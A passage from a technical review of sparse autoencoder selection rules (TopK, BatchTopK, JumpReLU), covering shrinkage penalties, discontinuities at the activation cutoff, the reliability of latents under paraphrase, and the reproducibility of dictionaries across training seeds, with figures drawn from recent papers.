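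The team didn't use refinement to look for shrinkage. Their closest test was to sort the scores for each image and average them by rank, for CLIP with k = 64. The top 64 scores were almost the same with the L1 penalty as without it. The penalty could have lowered them, because a latent that TopK rejects on one image may survive on another, with the same encoder weights and bias. Lowering the bias to reduce its rejected scores would also lower its magnitudes when it survives.

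The ratio penalty changed the surviving scores. The largest became substantially larger, and the rest fell off much faster with rank. Writing $a$ for the list of scores after a ReLU, the derivative of the ratio explains why:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\|a\|_1}{\|a\|_2} = \frac{1}{\|a\|_2}\left(1 - a_i\,\frac{\|a\|_1}{\|a\|_2^2}\right)$$

The penalty lowers scores below $\|a\|_2^2/\|a\|_1$ and raises scores above it. For the five scores of the complex token, the dividing line is 6.4, so the 8 and the 7 go up while the 6, the 5 and the 4.5 go down. A check of average magnitude could miss this shrinkage of weak latents and inflation of strong ones. The distortion may be smaller than this pattern suggests, because the decoder directions can also change, and different magnitudes may then be right for them.

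Jacquier and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on all the scores, including the ones TopK keeps. Explained variance then fell far more sharply as the penalty grew, as expected if shrinkage had returned.

Both original penalties also reduced the overfitting to k that Gao's team had found. When the researchers kept more latents at inference than in training, the error stayed nearly flat with either penalty instead of rising. This is probably because the penalties push rejected scores towards zero, so including them later adds little to the reconstruction.

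## 2026: latents close to the cutoff switch on and off

TopK, BatchTopK and a fixed threshold put the cutoff in different places, but under all three a latent's magnitude jumps when its score crosses the cutoff. If the cutoff is 5, a score of 5.01 gives a magnitude of 5.01, and a score of 4.99 gives a magnitude of 0. A ReLU has no such jump, because a latent's magnitude is already close to zero when it switches off.

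Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the jump in magnitude at the cutoff in public TopK autoencoders for the small Pythia models. Li switched off one active latent at one layer and recorded the effect on the autoencoder at the next layer. The set of active latents there changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in magnitudes. The median such latent's magnitude changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its score. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, the latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

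The language model itself doesn't seem to change so abruptly. Li compared two ways of predicting the next layer's magnitudes. Keeping the original active set gave a median error of 74% of the true change, while selecting again from the predicted scores gave 12%. But the more accurate magnitudes gave a worse estimate of how the model's choice between verb forms would shift. The latents that switched added up to a larger change than the one in the model's own activation. This was one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it suggests that part of the jump comes from the selection rule rather than the model.

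### Margins

The margin of an active latent is its score minus the cutoff. By that definition the weakest survivor always has a margin of 0, because its score is the cutoff. Li therefore measures from the highest rejected score, $s_{(k+1)}$, or from zero if that is higher:

$$\mu_i = s_i - \max(s_{(k+1)}, 0)$$

An active latent's margin is how far its score can fall, with the others unchanged, before it switches off. With k = 3 and scores of 9, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the three active latents have margins of 8.5, 0.7 and 0.4.

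The weakest latents kept are usually only slightly stronger than the strongest ones rejected. In Li's TopK pairs, the strongest rejected latent was typically 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025; a different Li) reports a median distance of 0.0001 in an autoencoder that keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents, though on a different scale.

### Paraphrases and the size of k

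Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters when someone rewords a text. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, combining dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents with k = 32, 64 and 128, and repeated each combination with three seeds. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that they kept the meaning. The main result concerns "rare" latents, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens:

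| k | Rare latents still active on the paraphrase | Texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The gap is the difference between the k-th largest score and the next largest. Averaged over k, the results for the three dictionary sizes were 57.5%, 58.9% and 57.0%, so dictionary size made little difference. The largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose.

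Scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so a larger k puts the cutoff in a more crowded place. That doesn't have to make any particular latent less reliable. Suppose the five highest scores on a text are 9, 5, 2, 1.9 and 1.8, and a paraphrase moves each by up to 0.3. With k = 2, the margins are 7 and 3, and both latents are safe. With k = 4, the same two latents have margins of 7.2 and 3.2, but the two new ones have margins of 0.2 and 0.1 and may switch off. The average reliability falls only because weak latents have joined the active set. (In the real experiment each k also has its own dictionary, so this can only be part of the effect.)

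This could explain why an earlier study, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), found the opposite trend. It used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, and counted how often the latent was active on them. Across seven autoencoder designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, reliability generally rose with L0 and fell with dictionary size. But two thirds of the example texts were those that activated the latent most strongly, where margins are large, and a higher L0 increases these margins by lowering the cutoff. The study also excluded latents that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens. The disagreement over dictionary size may come from the range tested, since the study's largest dictionaries had a million latents.

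### Outranked, or no longer positive

Huang's team then took 37,756 cases in which a latent was selected on the original text, sorted them by margin, and divided them into eight equal groups. In the group nearest the cutoff, the latent dropped out on the paraphrase in 94.1% of cases. The rate fell steadily to 0.6% in the farthest group.

A latent can switch off because other latents outrank it. Suppose it scores 5.2 on both a text and its paraphrase, but the paraphrase activates stronger latents that raise the cutoff from 5 to 5.5. The magnitude falls from 5.2 to 0 although the score hasn't changed, so the zero is misleading. A latent can also switch off because its own score falls to zero or below. If the score goes from 0.3 to −0.1, the latent switches off even if it is still among the k highest. The magnitude changes by 0.3 while the score changes by 0.4, and the zero is accurate because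 the encoder no longer detects the latent's feature.

None of the paper's tables separates the two causes, despite a promise in the text to do so, but the reported ranks allow a rough check. In the fourth group, 67.7% of the latents dropped out, and the group's average rank on the paraphrase was 99. If all the dropouts had been outranked, each would have ranked 129th or lower, and the latents that stayed would need an average rank of about 37. That is implausible, because the group's average rank on the original text was 72. Many dropouts must have stayed in the top 128 with a score that was no longer positive.

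Many of these texts therefore have fewer than 128 positive scores, so the 37,756 cases (128 per pair) probably include latents that were selected on the original but weren't active there either. If so, 94.1% overstates how often an active latent near the cutoff drops out. Huang's team also report that a latent's margin predicts dropping out with an AUROC of 0.728 at this layer, meaning that a latent that dropped out had the smaller margin in 73% of comparisons with one that stayed. The eight groups alone imply an AUROC of about 0.90, so the two figures must describe different sets of cases.

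### Training latents to keep their rank

To repair the problem, Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss. For each latent $i$ that is active on a text, it compares the latent's score on the paraphrase $x'$ with $B(x')$, a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\max\big(0,\; 0.01 - (s_i(x') - B(x'))\big)\big]$$

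The term is zero once the latent exceeds these competitors by 0.01. On 1,712 pairs of texts not used to choose the settings, it raised the reliability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points, from 46.7% to 55.5%, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the gain was 1.7 points, from a baseline of 92.9%. On Gemma 2 9B there was no gain (−0.8 points). Directly widening the gap at the cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced reliability.

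The gain may have little to do with meaning. In a separate check, the repair raised the share of cases in which rare latents stayed active on the true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%. But it also raised the share in which they were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%, so most of the improvement also appeared where the meaning was different.

The term doesn't require a latent's magnitudes on the two texts to agree either. If a latent has a magnitude of 5 on the original and its competitors on the paraphrase are at 2, a magnitude of 2.01 on the paraphrase is enough. If the competitors are at −0.3, a score of −0.29 is enough, although the latent is still inactive. The researchers found that the total contribution of rare latents on the paraphrase rose from 73.5% to 79.1% of their contribution on the original, but they didn't measure whether individual magnitudes matched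 better.

### What the paraphrase test measures

Each input in the test is an average over up to 64 tokens, and these averages may resemble each other much more than single tokens do. That would explain how latents active on at most 5% of tokens can be active on an unrelated text almost half the time. The dropout rates may therefore not apply when researchers run these autoencoders on single tokens, as they normally do.

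The frequency classes are another difficulty. In the largest dictionary at k = 128, about three quarters of the latents that are ever active fall below 0.5% and belong to no class. The average latent there is active on 1.04% of tokens, compared with 0.26% at k = 32, so the "rare" class contains different latents at different k. The loss of reliability is also less specific to rare latents than the paper claims. When width and k grew together from 3,072 and 32 to 12,288 and 128, reliability fell from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare latents and from 68.3% to 61.7% for those active on 5% to 50% of tokens. Another table lists 45.4% instead of 58.5%, apparently for the same autoencoders. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of k, so the comparison between values of k is more trustworthy than any single reliability figure.

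Nobody has separated the failures from the correct dropouts, in which a paraphrase removes the very word that a latent responds to.

### A fixed threshold has no competitors

With a fixed threshold θ, whether a latent is active depends only on its own score. If θ is 4.8, a latent with a score of 5.2 on both texts stays active on both, whatever the other latents' scores are. Its activation still drops from about 4.8 to 0 when its score falls below the threshold.

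The link between margin and reliability should therefore carry over to JumpReLU, with the margin measured from the threshold θ. Huang's team checked this on one public JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope. The dropout rate was 61.8% for the latents nearest the threshold, 1.5% for those farthest from it, and about 24% overall. In the nearest group, the average score fell by 0.43 on the paraphrase. The dropout rates are lower than those for TopK, but the two sets aren't comparable, because the model is different and the TopK tally probably includes latents that were never active.

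The effect of k should carry over only in part. A larger budget lowers θ and admits weaker latents with small margins, but how close competing latents are to the cutoff no longer matters. The rank-based repair would need a new target, such as keeping the paraphrase's score above θ. A paraphrase that lowered every score by 10% would also switch off the latent at 5.2, though it wouldn't change TopK's ranking. Huang's team did not test BatchTopK or vary the budget of a thresholded autoencoder, so these predictions are untested on paraphrases.

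Baker and Li's experiments with random noise give some support for the difference. They trained autoencoders with noise added to the scores before selection. In TopK and BatchTopK, reconstruction got worse the more the noise changed which latents were active, whereas in JumpReLU the noise changed how many were active.

### Stability across training seeds

A larger k also makes dictionaries less reproducible. Researchers measure reproducibility by training the same autoencoder from different random initializations and looking for latents with similar decoder directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders were less reproducible than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity.

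Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small at their main setting. They called a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. As k rose from 32 to 80, the unstable share of the dictionary rose from 5.3% to 11.8%. At k = 64, the share was 9.7% for BatchTopK and 9.8% for TopK, while JumpReLU stayed between 3.4% and 4.9% at every L0 tested. Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and less often had very large magnitudes, so they may also be near the cutoff more often.

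Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same trend on Pythia-70m. With three seeds, 64.2% of latents were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. The drop at 256 probably has a separate cause, because 69% of that dictionary's latents were dead and k was half the number of dimensions. "Crowding" in the title refers to how close a latent's decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbours, rather than to crowding at the cutoff. Latents that were crowded in this sense were more stable.

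Lim's team also found that, at k = 64 and 128, the activations of a stable latent and its best match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens. So when two runs find the same direction, they mostly agree on where it is active and how strongly, although a correlation would miss a constant difference in scale.

Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the cutoff and not from the latents' directions. Li took a map of how latents at one layer affect those at the next and translated it from one training run to another. Much of the map disappeared when each run kept only its own active latents. The second run had learned latents for the missing effects, but their scores fell just below the cutoff.
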